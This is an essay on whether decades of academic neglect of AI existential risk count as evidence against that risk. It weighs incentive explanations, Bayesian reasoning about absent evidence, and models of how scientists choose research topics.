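# Whether academic incentives explain away the neglect of AI risk as evidence against it

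## The argument from academic neglect and the reply from incentives

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Alan Turing and a few others raised it in the early decades of computing, but for a long time very few academics worked on it. The argument from neglect treats that record as evidence that the risk is unimportant, on the grounds that the experts best placed to study it would have done so if it deserved study. The usual reply is an incentive explanation, which attributes the neglect to rewards, careers, funding or reputation rather than to the merits of the question. On this view, universities rewarded researchers for working on other things, and would have done so whether or not AI risk mattered.

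### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Academics compete with one another to find important truths.
2. If a question is important, that competition will therefore draw academics to it.
3. For decades, AI risk drew very few academics.
4. So AI risk is probably not important.

The argument is probabilistic, so it can hold even if academics sometimes miss important questions, as long as they miss them much less often than they pass over unimportant ones.

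Premise 1 relies on a picture usually called the marketplace of ideas, which comes from the law of free speech. Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in the US Supreme Court case *Abrams v. United States* in 1919, argued that the best test of a truth is whether it can win acceptance in open competition. Applied to universities, the idea is roughly that a researcher who discovers something important earns citations, a better job and perhaps a prize, while a researcher who works on trivia earns less. Some ambitious person will therefore notice an important question that everyone else has ignored and take it up, much as a trader buys an underpriced share. If nobody has worked on a question for thirty years, thousands of people who stood to gain from it have chosen to work on something else.

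Holmes meant competition among opinions that people already voice. The argument from neglect also requires that competition lead people to raise the right questions. A market can sort the goods it offers very well and still leave out useful ones. Drug companies compete fiercely, yet they seldom pay for large trials of cheap drugs whose patents have expired, because no company could recover the cost. The lack of trials is therefore little evidence about whether those drugs work.

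### Cowen's challenge

In May 2023, George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen made one of the most quoted claims in this debate on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. He said he had asked well-informed acquaintances for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, but after 20 years or so of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done." For COVID or climate change, he pointed out, anyone can look at many models, object to their assumptions, and see how they fare against data. His remarks appear in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who expect AI to destroy mankind write. Cowen's own post, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, shares the episode's description, which says such people need to make a more convincing case.

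Cowen had already described the kind of model he wanted in his April 2023 blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* The post responded to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that a Darwinian process would favor AI systems over people and who put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen asked for a model with two simple assumptions. The first is that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, so selection should favor pleasing systems for at least a while. The second is that people can set terms for AI systems, as an employer does for staff, and stop investing in systems that shirk. He wanted a model in the economist's sense, with actors who have motives and choices, and some account of where those choices lead.

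None of this is quite the argument from neglect. Cowen said on the podcast that no idea should be dismissed, and he attributed the lack of a model to the worriers, who in his view had never joined the discourse of science. He does not think AI is a minor subject either. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists him among nearly 2,000 signatories of a July 2026 statement urging economists and others to study what radically more powerful AI would do to the economy, although the risk the statement names is mass job displacement, not extinction. Still, someone who trusts the marketplace picture will take 20 years without a model as a sign that there was nothing to model.

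The claim that no model existed was false. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a game-theoretic model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, more care slows it down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. The paper first came out as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then appeared in the journal *AI and Society* (Armstrong et al., 2016). In 2016 the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* also accepted *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which uses fault trees, a standard tool of risk analysis, to show which combinations of events could end in catastrophe.

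There was more work outside the journals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* offered Cowen a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into a chain of conditions and multiplies their probabilities, though the commenter doubted that Cowen would like it. A few months after the podcast, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's chain into a working computer model that readers could inspect and alter. Other defenders of AI-risk research named Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's forecasts of when AI might transform the economy and how fast. Those forecasts are models, but they stop at the transformed economy and don't model deaths from AI.

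That gap is the best defense of Cowen's position. The race model, too, assumes that a careless winner may cause a disaster, then calculates how careless the winner will be. Carlsmith assigned the probabilities in his chain by judgment. These models mostly assume the step that Cowen most doubted, from powerful AI to the end of the world, and none of them had been tested against data in the way he admired in epidemiology.

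Some commenters answered that no such test was possible. One, on LessWrong, imagined going back 10 million years and asking for a model, testable against data, of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate, so anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about weapons. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had a low opinion of AI-risk research, also thought mathematical modeling was premature and called it a "pretense of knowledge." If these two are right, tested models are scarce because the subject is hard to model, and they would be just as scarce if the danger were real.

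Cowen has since claimed vindication for a related view, that talk of AI doom needs peer review and formal modeling. His post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) quotes, as proof, a critique by the blogger titotal of *AI 2027*, a forecast published online in April 2025. According to titotal, the forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to a growth curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years almost regardless of where it starts. The episode supports Cowen on peer review, since the damaging criticism came after many people had read the forecast. But the criticism concerns how soon powerful AI will come, which has little bearing on whether the risk is worth studying.

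Joining the discourse of science was also harder than the invitation suggested. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on existential risk and economic growth of roughly the sort Cowen had requested. Growiec says journals rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. Other papers have been accepted, including Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), which weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction and was published in a leading economics journal the following year.

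### What the incentive reply attacks

People who give the incentive reply accept premise 3, that few academics worked on AI risk. They deny premise 1, that academics compete to find important truths. Academics compete for posts, publications, grants and standing, which editors, hiring committees and funders hand out. Those people often reward importance, but when they reward something else, competition draws researchers away from the important question, and fiercer competition does so more strongly. Premise 2 is then unsupported. The conclusion could still be true, since AI risk might be both unimportant and badly rewarded.

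A sensible version of the reply claims only that academia poorly rewarded work on AI risk, a question that offered little data and that the public knew mainly from science fiction. If academics never followed importance at all, expert silence would mean nothing on any subject, and hardly anyone believes that. The narrower claim needs evidence specific to AI risk. Growiec's seven rejections provide a little, but they are one disappointed author's experience with one paper, and editors also reject papers because they are weak.

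Premise 2 can also fail for innocent reasons. Researchers may never have heard of a question, or may see that it matters but not know how to make progress on it.

### Neglect, rejection and failed search

"Experts have not found any danger" can describe three different situations. Neglect means that the experts best placed to study a question have studied it little or not at all. Rejection means that experts have examined a claim and judged it false or unsupported. A failed search means that experts have looked hard for evidence of something and not found it.

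Suppose a tenant reports a smell of gas. If the gas company never sends anyone, that is neglect. If an engineer comes, listens to the tenant and decides that the smell is fresh paint, that is rejection. If the engineer checks every pipe with a detector and finds no gas, that is a failed search. The company has found no leak in any of these cases, but they should not reassure the tenant equally. Premise 3 is only about neglect. Even Growiec's seven rejections are mostly neglect in this sense, because the editors declined to have experts examine the claim.

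A question's importance is how much would be gained by answering it correctly, given the probability and size of what is at stake, so a question can be important even if the alarming answer is probably false. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Someone can therefore be 99 percent confident that AI will kill nobody and still rank the question among the most important there are. Neglect is evidence against the question's importance only if it suggests that the probability of catastrophe is far below 1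 percent, or that study could not improve anyone's decisions.

Tractability, meaning how readily researchers can make progress, is a separate factor. The Indian newspaper DT Next quotes Jones as saying that the question of how much to spend at first seemed to him "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics." He found a way to address it, but many economists may have had the same first reaction and gone back to questions they knew how to answer. Their silence would then reflect the limits of their tools.

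### How much silence proves

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a comparison. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Say a friend has promised to phone if her train is late, and she forgets such promises one time in ten. The phone does not ring. If the train is on time, silence is certain. If it is late, silence has a probability of 0.1. So the ratio is

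P(no call | on time) / P(no call | late) = 1 / 0.1 = 10

in favor of the train's being on time. To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds that held beforehand. If one train in three on that line runs late, the odds on punctuality start at 2 to 1 and rise to 20 to 1, and the chance of a late train drops from 33 percent to about 5 percent. With a friend who forgets half the time, the ratio is only 2 and the chance of a late train is still 20 percent. If she never phones anyone, the ratio is 1, and the silence is worthless.

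For AI risk the corresponding ratio is

P(neglect | unimportant) / P(neglect | important)

People who hold the marketplace picture think an important question would almost surely have attracted many researchers, so they think the bottom number, the probability of neglect if the question is important, is small. Its size depends on what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage, a community's tendency to find and report a fact of some kind if there is one. The incentive explanation, if correct, makes the bottom number larger. The top number is the probability of neglect if the question is unimportant. Academics study many unimportant questions, so unimportance does not guarantee neglect, and that alone lowers the ratio somewhat.

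Philosophers also describe what the incentive reply does using John Pollock's work on defeaters, which are pieces of information that take away a reason for believing something. A visitor to an unfamiliar town sees no diners in a restaurant at eight on a Saturday evening and concludes that the food is bad. If a friend then mentions having eaten superbly there last week, that is a rebutting defeater, because it directly supports the opposite conclusion. If the visitor instead learns that the police closed the street at six, he has an undercutting defeater. The empty room is no longer a reason to think the food is bad, but the closure doesn't suggest that the food is good either, so he is left with whatever opinion of the restaurant he had before he looked in.

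The incentive explanation works like the closed street. If academic rewards kept researchers away from AI risk, their absence is weaker evidence against the risk, but this doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. A rebutting defeater would have to concern AI itself, such as an experiment in which AI systems behave dangerously. Advocates sometimes go from "academics ignored this for bad reasons" to "so it must be right," but the second claim needs its own evidence.

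Undercutting also comes in degrees. If the police closed the street only to cars, and most customers walk, the empty tables are still some evidence against the restaurant. Similarly, showing that academic incentives were bad leaves open whether they cancel the inference from neglect or only weaken it. The reply may also excuse too much, since the champion of any idea that universities ignore can say that nobody there had a reason to study it.

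## When the silence of experts counts as evidence

People draw conclusions from silence every day. *Spreading the Credit* (Palermos, 2015) gives the example of someone who has had the radio on for 20 minutes, has heard nothing about protests in the city center, and concludes that there are none. She assumes that if there were a protest, she would have heard about it by now. That assumption is probably true of protests and a local radio station, but it would be false of burglaries.

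The argument from neglect has the same structure, with academics in place of the radio station. It assumes that if AI risk were important, academics would have taken it up and other people would have heard about it. In 2010 Sanford Goldberg set out five conditions and argued that a belief of this kind counts as knowledge if all five hold. Checking them against the decades before about 2015 shows where the argument is weak.

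### Goldberg's five conditions

Goldberg's condition of source existence is that some group in the community must be disposed to report on the kind of matter in question. For AI risk, the thousands of AI researchers whom universities employed before 2015 partly met this condition. Most of them worked on getting machines to do particular tasks, and no established discipline studied what far more capable machines would do to the world, in the way that seismology studies earthquakes. A handful of people did treat the question as theirs, including the staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they were not silent. Someone who relies on the silence of AI researchers in general has to assume that they would have spoken up about a danger outside their daily work. Some of them probably would have, since they knew the machines best.

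Reliable coverage, the condition that the incentive explanation challenges, means that the source is good at uncovering truths of the relevant kind and making them public. A radio listener can check this, because protests happen often and she can compare the station's reports with what her friends saw. Nobody could check it for AI risk, because no AI catastrophe had happened and academics therefore had no record, good or bad, of foreseeing one. Their record in chemistry is only a rough guide, because a source can cover one subject well and another badly.

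Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, say a source has good coverage of a domain when, for a high proportion of claims in it, a person gets evidence for the claim from the source if and only if the claim is true. Where this holds, they argue, lacking good evidence for a claim amounts to having good evidence against it. But a source can meet one half of this condition without the other. Academics might seldom raise false alarms yet still miss many real dangers, in which case we could trust their warnings but not infer safety from their silence.

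The condition of sufficient interval is that the listener must give the source enough time to report. Twenty minutes of radio may be long enough to hear about a protest, but 20 seconds is not. How much time academics needed depends on the claim. They could not discover that some kind of advanced system behaves dangerously until they had the system, and before 2015 nobody had built anything close. But they needed only an argument to see that the question deserved study, and the question had been around since Turing. The argument from neglect is about the second claim, so the interval was probably long enough, although a researcher could still have thought that study should wait until there was something to examine.

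The last two conditions concern the listener. The silence condition requires that she has come across no relevant report, and the receptivity condition requires that she would have come across one if the source had made it. Cowen's challenge shows how a listener can meet the first without meeting the second. He had looked for a model but had not come across the ten-year-old one by Armstrong and colleagues. If he could miss it, an ordinary newspaper reader before 2015 could have missed much more. Pedersen and Kallestrup endorse a related requirement from the philosopher Axel Gelfert, that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A technical report that only a small circle reads does not meet this requirement.

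So reliable coverage is in serious doubt, and the listener often has less reason to rely on experts' silence than she thinks, for which she is partly responsible. Palermos argues, against Goldberg's account, that whether a belief based on such silence is justified depends on how well she has adjusted her expectations to what her community actually reports. Someone who expects universities to cover hypothetical technologies as thoroughly as sports reporters cover football transfers has adjusted her expectations badly.

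Silence that fails the test may still be evidence. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that Goldberg takes the five conditions to be sufficient for the degree of reliability that knowledge requires, and a listener can have some evidence without having knowledge. Saying how much evidence she has requires probabilities.

### Missing evidence and probability

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld invoked when UN inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Let H be the hypothesis that a bear has visited a cabin, and E the observation of bear tracks in the snow outside. Tracks are evidence of a bear because they are more probable if a bear came than if none did:

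P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

Under either hypothesis, the probability of seeing tracks and the probability of not seeing them add up to 1. It follows that

P(not E | not H) > P(not E | H)

Clean snow therefore lowers the probability of a bear, and the motto is false whenever the missing observation would have been evidence and the hypothesis was still open. Stephens adds that this does not determine how far the probability drops, which may be very little.

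Stephens gives two ways the first inequality can fail. Suppose a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Clean snow is then just as probable with a bear as without one, so it is not evidence either way. Or suppose nobody goes outside to look. The probability of seeing tracks is then close to zero whether or not a bear came, so not seeing any is again no evidence. Stephens applies the point to medicine, where the lack of reports of a drug's harmful side effects is no evidence that it has none if nobody has looked for them.

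Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn had used drugs to work out how strong such evidence is when somebody does look. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, restate the example. A test for toxicity has a sensitivity, n, which is the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. It also has a selectivity, l, which is the probability that it shows none if the drug is harmless. If h is the probability of toxicity before the test, Bayes' theorem gives

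P(harmless | clean test) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

If a drug has an even chance of being toxic, and a test for toxicity has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.95, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is harmless from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If the sensitivity is only 0.1, so that the test misses nine toxic drugs in ten, a clean result raises the probability to about 51 percent. At a sensitivity of 0.05, it doesn't change the probability at all. A clean test counts in the drug's favor only if l is greater than 1 − n, which is Stephens's inequality in other symbols.

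A positive result on the good test would raise the probability of toxicity to about 95 percent, so it is slightly stronger evidence than a clean result. Starting from even odds, positive results are stronger whenever the selectivity is higher than the sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn think real tests often meet these conditions. Ordinary people seem to judge in a similar way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convincing short arguments were, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. Source reliability made a much larger difference, with averages of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones.

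Many real silences follow a partial search. Hahn and colleagues imagine an office picnic whose organizer, when asked whether Smith is coming, answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but confidence should rise with the number of replies, and if everybody has replied, Smith is coming. Philosophers and computer scientists call a record "closed" to the extent that it is complete. A railway timetable is nearly closed, so if it doesn't list Hatfield as a stop, a passenger can conclude that the train won't stop there. The academic literature on AI risk before 2015 was much less complete, like the picnic organizer's inbox after three replies.

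### When a missing argument is a reason against

Cowen's complaint was about a missing argument, and arguments are not tracks in the snow. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, built a model for this case. Their own example is the existence of God, but the model is general. It has three variables:

- H is the hypothesis, for example that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
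- F is the proposition that one has not yet found a good argument for H.
- Y is the number of good arguments for H that exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

Eva and Hartmann make four assumptions. First, the person is not certain how many good arguments for H exist. Second, the more there are, the more probable H is, or at least it is no less probable. Third, the more there are, the less likely she is to have found none. Fourth, once she knows how many exist, her failure to find one has no further bearing on H. If she learned that there were exactly ten, for example, not having found any of them would not affect the probability of H.

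Under these assumptions, F lowers the probability of H if there are two numbers she thinks possible such that, with the larger one, H is strictly more probable and a failure to find any argument is strictly less probable. The proof works because F shifts belief toward the smaller number, where H is less probable.

Some invented figures make this easier to follow. Suppose there are either no good arguments for H or two, with even odds. H has a probability of 10 percent if there are none and 50 percent if there are two, so it starts at 30 percent. Someone searches carefully, in a way that would miss both arguments only one time in five. If she finds nothing, the probability of H becomes

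(0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

Her failure to find anything cuts the probability of H from 30 percent to about 17 percent. For someone who has not searched and would have found nothing either way, the 0.2 becomes 1, and the probability stays at 30 percent. Cowen was somewhere between the two because his search was real but patchy, so his finding nothing should have moved him less than he supposed.

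The most pressing objection, as Eva and Hartmann acknowledge, is that the same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. A person who has met no good argument that God exists may also have met no good argument that God does not exist, and if she counts only the first fact, she is ignoring half her evidence. They accept that this strongly restricts the argument, which they say is legitimate only in special contexts where a person may ignore possible arguments on the other side. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought that claims of existence are such a context. Nobody has a separate proof that green goblins do not exist, and nobody needs one, because the lack of any argument for them is enough to reject them.

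The dispute depends partly on whether AI catastrophe is like a green goblin. Someone who thinks it is will say that a disaster is an event, and whoever predicts an event has to supply the reason. But "people will keep control of machines more capable than themselves" is also a substantive prediction, and before 2015 it had no tested model behind it either. Hanson's asymmetry is hard to apply when both sides are forecasting something that has never happened. If it doesn't apply, a reader who treats the missing argument for catastrophe as evidence against it has to treat the missing argument for safety the same way.

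### Why a failed search is stronger evidence than neglect

Stephens's model covers only cases where somebody has searched, and in cases of neglect hardly anybody has. Neglect can still be evidence, because a decision not to search can itself be informative. If the cabin's owner always goes out to check for tracks when his dog barks, and tonight he has stayed in bed, a visitor can infer that the dog was quiet and that there is probably no bear. The inference works only because the owner's decision depends on the dog's barking, which in turn depends on whether there is a bear.

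Oaksford and Hahn's drug example can be extended to show the size of the difference. Suppose toxicologists cannot test every drug. The chemistry gives them hints, so they test 60 percent of toxic drugs and 30 percent of harmless ones. For a drug that they left alone, the likelihood ratio is

P(untested | harmless) / P(untested | toxic) = 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

in favor of its being harmless. From even odds, that raises the probability of harmlessness to about 64 percent. For a drug that they did test, with the good test described above, a clean result has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.1, or 9.5. The choice to test it counts slightly the other way, because toxicologists pick toxic drugs twice as often as harmless ones, and this halves the ratio to 4.75. The drug is still about 83 percent likely to be harmless, so the failed search is much better evidence than the neglect.

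Now suppose that toxicologists choose the drugs that are cheapest to buy, and test 30 percent of the toxic ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. The ratio for an untested drug falls to 0.7 / 0.7, which is 1, so neglect is no evidence. The ratio for a clean test is still 9.5. An argument from neglect therefore relies on an assumption that an argument from a failed search doesn't, that experts' choice of what to examine tracks the property in question. That property is toxicity for the drugs and importance for the questions academics choose to study. An argument from a failed search does rely on the test being sensitive, but toxicologists can check that by trying the test on drugs they already know to be toxic.

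Neglect can be stronger evidence than a failed search if the search used a very poor test and the experts choose what to study almost perfectly. If toxicologists still tested 30 percent of harmless drugs, they would have to test about 93 percent of toxic ones before their decision not to test a drug was as informative as a clean test, with its likelihood ratio of 9.5. On figures like these, anyone who gives academic neglect the weight of a good failed search is assuming that academics overlook fewer than one in ten important questions. In the case of AI risk, there was no failed search to cite, because the advanced systems that researchers would have had to examine did not exist.

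### Critics who go unheard or unanswered

The discussion so far has assumed that experts report what they know. Joshi's *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* considers what follows if they have reasons to keep quiet. In Joshi's example, three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know the same two good reasons to think the dam will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break, but keeps it private because doubts are unwelcome. With two reasons against one, each concludes that the dam is safe. But if all the reasons weigh the same, their combined evidence suggests the dam will break, because together they know three reasons to think so and only two to think it will hold.

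Joshi concludes that an engineer who knows about the pressure should be less confident in the dam, even though she has learned nothing new about the dam itself. He calls the pressure a partial defeater because it makes her evidence more likely to be a lopsided sample of what exists. He adds that pressure can also keep research from starting. If nineteenth-century physicists had attached enough stigma to doubting Newton, he suggests, they would have discouraged potential Einsteins from beginning the research that exposed the flaws in Newton's theory. The engineers' silence is like the friend hiding the bear tracks, and research that never starts is like the cabin where nobody goes outside. Joshi also considers the objection that people often weigh evidence badly, so social pressure may do good by keeping false theories from spreading. If that is right, pressure against a topic is a weaker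 reason for doubt than it is in the dam example.

*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) describes how Joshi went further in 2025, building on an argument by the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright. Wright argues that laypeople cannot assess the evidence for a scientific claim, so they have to trust experts, and that this trust requires assurance that the experts can answer any objection that might undermine the claim. Because laypeople cannot tell serious objections from silly ones, nobody may censor even the silly ones. Joshi adds that experts must actually answer the objections, and do so publicly. He also extends the requirement to experts themselves, since a climatologist can judge the evidence in one narrow specialty but has to trust others on the rest of climatology. On this view, if objections go unanswered, nearly everyone loses the right to rely on nearly all of science.

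Levy first replies that Joshi's remedy would not work. A person who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one also cannot tell a good answer from an impressive-sounding evasion, so watching experts respond would not restore her trust. He then argues that she does not need to watch them, because she can rely on a condition modeled on Goldberg's, that if the objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. Levy breaks this into three claims she must be justified in believing: that experts would have addressed the objection if it were worth addressing, that they would have changed their minds if it were good enough, and that she would have heard if they had.

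Levy says the third claim limits the reply. Suppose a video argues that the standard range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles should be 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius instead of 2.5 to 4. A viewer cannot dismiss it on the grounds that she would have heard if it were true, because no newspaper would report such a small revision. She can use the condition only for the broad outlines of matters that bear on public policy. Levy also concedes that it gives her no way to check from the inside whether the experts are reliable. Someone who uses it to dismiss bad objections to good science may be in exactly the same state of mind as someone who uses it to dismiss good objections to bad science.

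Levy does not discuss questions that no expert took up, and his reply does not easily extend to them. His argument for the first two claims starts from a case where people already have good reason to trust what experts believe. If experts are reliable on climate, they must be reliable at noticing and weighing objections to their beliefs about climate. When experts have never examined a question, they have no belief about it to trust, so we cannot infer in the same way that they would have noticed what was wrong with it. The second and third claims are about experts changing their minds, which requires them to have formed an opinion first.

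A defender of the argument from neglect might answer that AI researchers implicitly believed their field was safe to pursue. Warnings from Turing onward would then count as objections to that belief, and by Levy's reasoning the lack of a response would suggest that they did not deserve one. This answer has some force for researchers who had read the warnings and thought about them, although their silence then begins to look like rejection rather than neglect. For the others, it assumes that people skilled at building AI systems could also reliably judge the long-run dangers of much more powerful ones, and the doubt about source existence applies again to that assumption. A defender who wanted to extend Levy's condition from objections to whole questions would need separate evidence that researchers choose what to work on by how much it matters.

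## How academic rewards steer researchers away from a question

When researchers decide what to work on next, they consider whether a project will succeed, how much credit success would bring, and what colleagues will say about them for trying. Each of these can be related to how much the question matters, but none is a direct measure of it. Neglect is good evidence that a question is unimportant if these rewards keep researchers away mainly from unimportant questions, but it is no evidence if they keep researchers away from important and unimportant questions alike. Similarly, if toxicologists chose which drugs to test by price, the fact that a drug was untested would not make it more likely to be harmless.

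### A model of the choice

Suppose that a researcher picks whichever project has the highest value of

p × C − R

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, C is the credit that success would bring, and R is the damage to her reputation from working on the topic, which she suffers whether or not she succeeds. A conventional question might offer a 60 percent chance of success, 10 units of credit and no damage. A speculative one might offer three times the credit, but only a 10 percent chance of success and 1 unit of damage:

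Conventional: 0.6 × 10 = 6

Speculative: 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2

She chooses the conventional question. She would switch only if

0.1 × C − 1 > 6, which means C > 70

An onlooker who sees her skip the speculative question can infer that success would have brought her no more than 70 units. He cannot tell whether it would have brought 5 or 60, because she would have ignored the question either way. If credit reflects importance, her choice is evidence that the question is not extraordinarily important, but very weak evidence that it matters less than the one she chose.

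The threshold is (6 + R) / p, where R is the damage to her reputation and p is her chance of success. In this example, the poor odds raise it more than the stigma does. Removing the stigma would still leave the threshold at 60, while doubling her chance of success would lower it to 35.

But universities employ thousands of researchers with different talents. Someone with a 0.3 chance of success on the speculative question would expect a net payoff of 0.3 × 30 − 1 = 8 and would take it up. If a large profession contains a few such people, neglect by everyone is better evidence than neglect by one person, because it implies that the question did not appeal even to those best suited to it. AI risk did attract a few people, which is roughly what the model predicts for a question with decent credit and poor odds.

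Academic credit may also fail to reflect how important the work is. A chemist who finds a cure wins a prize because people can see patients recover, but a researcher whose warning helps prevent a catastrophe may get no credit, because nobody sees the catastrophe that was avoided. If people ignore a warning about extinction and it proves correct, no one will survive to credit the researcher who gave it.

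### Credit for being first

Science's priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, at the expense of everyone close behind. Philosophers' defense of the rule is some of the best support for the premise that competition draws academics to important questions. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats the rule as a way to divide effort among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible.

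In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models. But suppose they all want the prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As more chemists take up X-ray work, each one's chance shrinks, until some do better by switching to models.

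Suppose 100 chemists must choose between X-rays and model-building, and that with enough people X-rays have a 60 percent chance of success and model-building has a 30 percent chance. By Kitcher's formula, about 67 chemists settle on X-rays and 33 on models, and each has roughly a 0.9 percent chance of the prize. Personal ambition thus divides the labor sensibly. A question that everyone has ignored should also attract researchers, because whoever takes it up has no rivals. The priority rule by itself therefore makes an important question less likely to go unstudied.

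Kitcher also found an exception for methods that yield very little until several people work on them. Suppose that each method needs 20 chemists to reach its full promise and that all 100 start on X-rays, so that each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. By his equation for such cases, a chemist who leaves alone to build models has a chance of about 0.2 percent, so she stays, as does everyone else. Three who left together would do slightly better than before. In a community ten times as large, with methods that need ten times as many people, 30 would have to leave together. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories can solve the problem by taking their students with them.

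A bigger prize could also solve the problem. If model-building led to a different discovery with its own prize, a lone chemist in the smaller community would leave X-rays once that prize was almost three times as large. In the larger community, it would have to be about 27 times as large. A question's importance can overcome this barrier, but only if the prize grows with it, and in a big profession the question must be very important.

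Researchers competing for a discovery also need to know what would count as making it, as the chemists did with the structure. Before 2015, it was hard to say what result would show whether advanced AI was dangerous, so researchers had no obvious discovery to compete for.

Researchers who lose a race to publish first still get much of the credit, so they have less reason to leave crowded fields for empty ones than the priority rule implies. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied more than 1,600 races in a database of protein structures between 1999 and 2017 (described in Kellogg Insight, 2025). Teams that came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations over the next five years.

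The rule can also leave important work undone. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens's defense of the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule discourages anyone from checking, because the credit has already gone to whoever reported the finding first. Replication matters a great deal to science, so it would be a mistake to infer from its neglect that it is unimportant.

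### Getting a publishable result

Even a researcher with no rivals needs something to publish. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to measure how often biomedical chemists take risks. They counted two chemicals as linked when both appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent of links repeated a known connection, 12.4 percent connected known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, even as the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

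The rarer strategies brought more citations when they worked. Papers with a new chemical averaged 12.90 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers that only repeated known links 8.38. Foster and colleagues made the same comparison as the model above, counting citations as credit and leaving out damage to reputation. A project with a new link can expect as many citations as a repeat if it is 0.76 times as likely to succeed, since 0.76 × 11.00 is about 8.4. For a new chemical, the figure is 0.65. They thought the true chances were probably worse, in which case a chemist who wants citations would do better to repeat known links. This was a judgment, because they had no record of failed projects.

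If Foster and colleagues are right, chemists mostly avoided the kind of work that other scientists valued most when it succeeded. Winners of 137 different prizes used the risky strategies more often than other chemists did, and Foster and colleagues think the hope of exceptional recognition explains why chemists take as many risks as they do. That hope helps the argument from neglect because it gives ambitious people a reason to try something big, but only where their profession would recognize the achievement.

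Universities would find it difficult to pay researchers for taking good risks regardless of whether they succeed. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) adapts an economic model of contracts to explain why. Nobody can directly observe how hard a researcher worked or how risky her project was, so three years of risky work that leads nowhere look much like three years of idleness. A community that wants people to work hard therefore has to reward results, which discourages risk.

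Researchers who do publish something unusual may also wait a long time for credit. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined about 660,000 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave it a higher score if those journals were far apart in subject. Eighty-nine percent of papers had no such pair. The "highly novel" papers were those with the top 1 percent of scores in each field.

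After 15 years, highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds than papers with no new pairs of being among the 1 percent most cited. They were also more likely to be among the least cited. But over periods shorter than three years they were less likely to be top-cited, so a hiring committee that counted citations after two years would have underrated them. They also appeared in journals whose Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, was about 17 percent lower. Their eventual success came from other disciplines, where their odds of being top-cited were 95 percent higher. They had no significant advantage in their own field, which is bad for a researcher's career because people in her own field usually decide whether to hire her.

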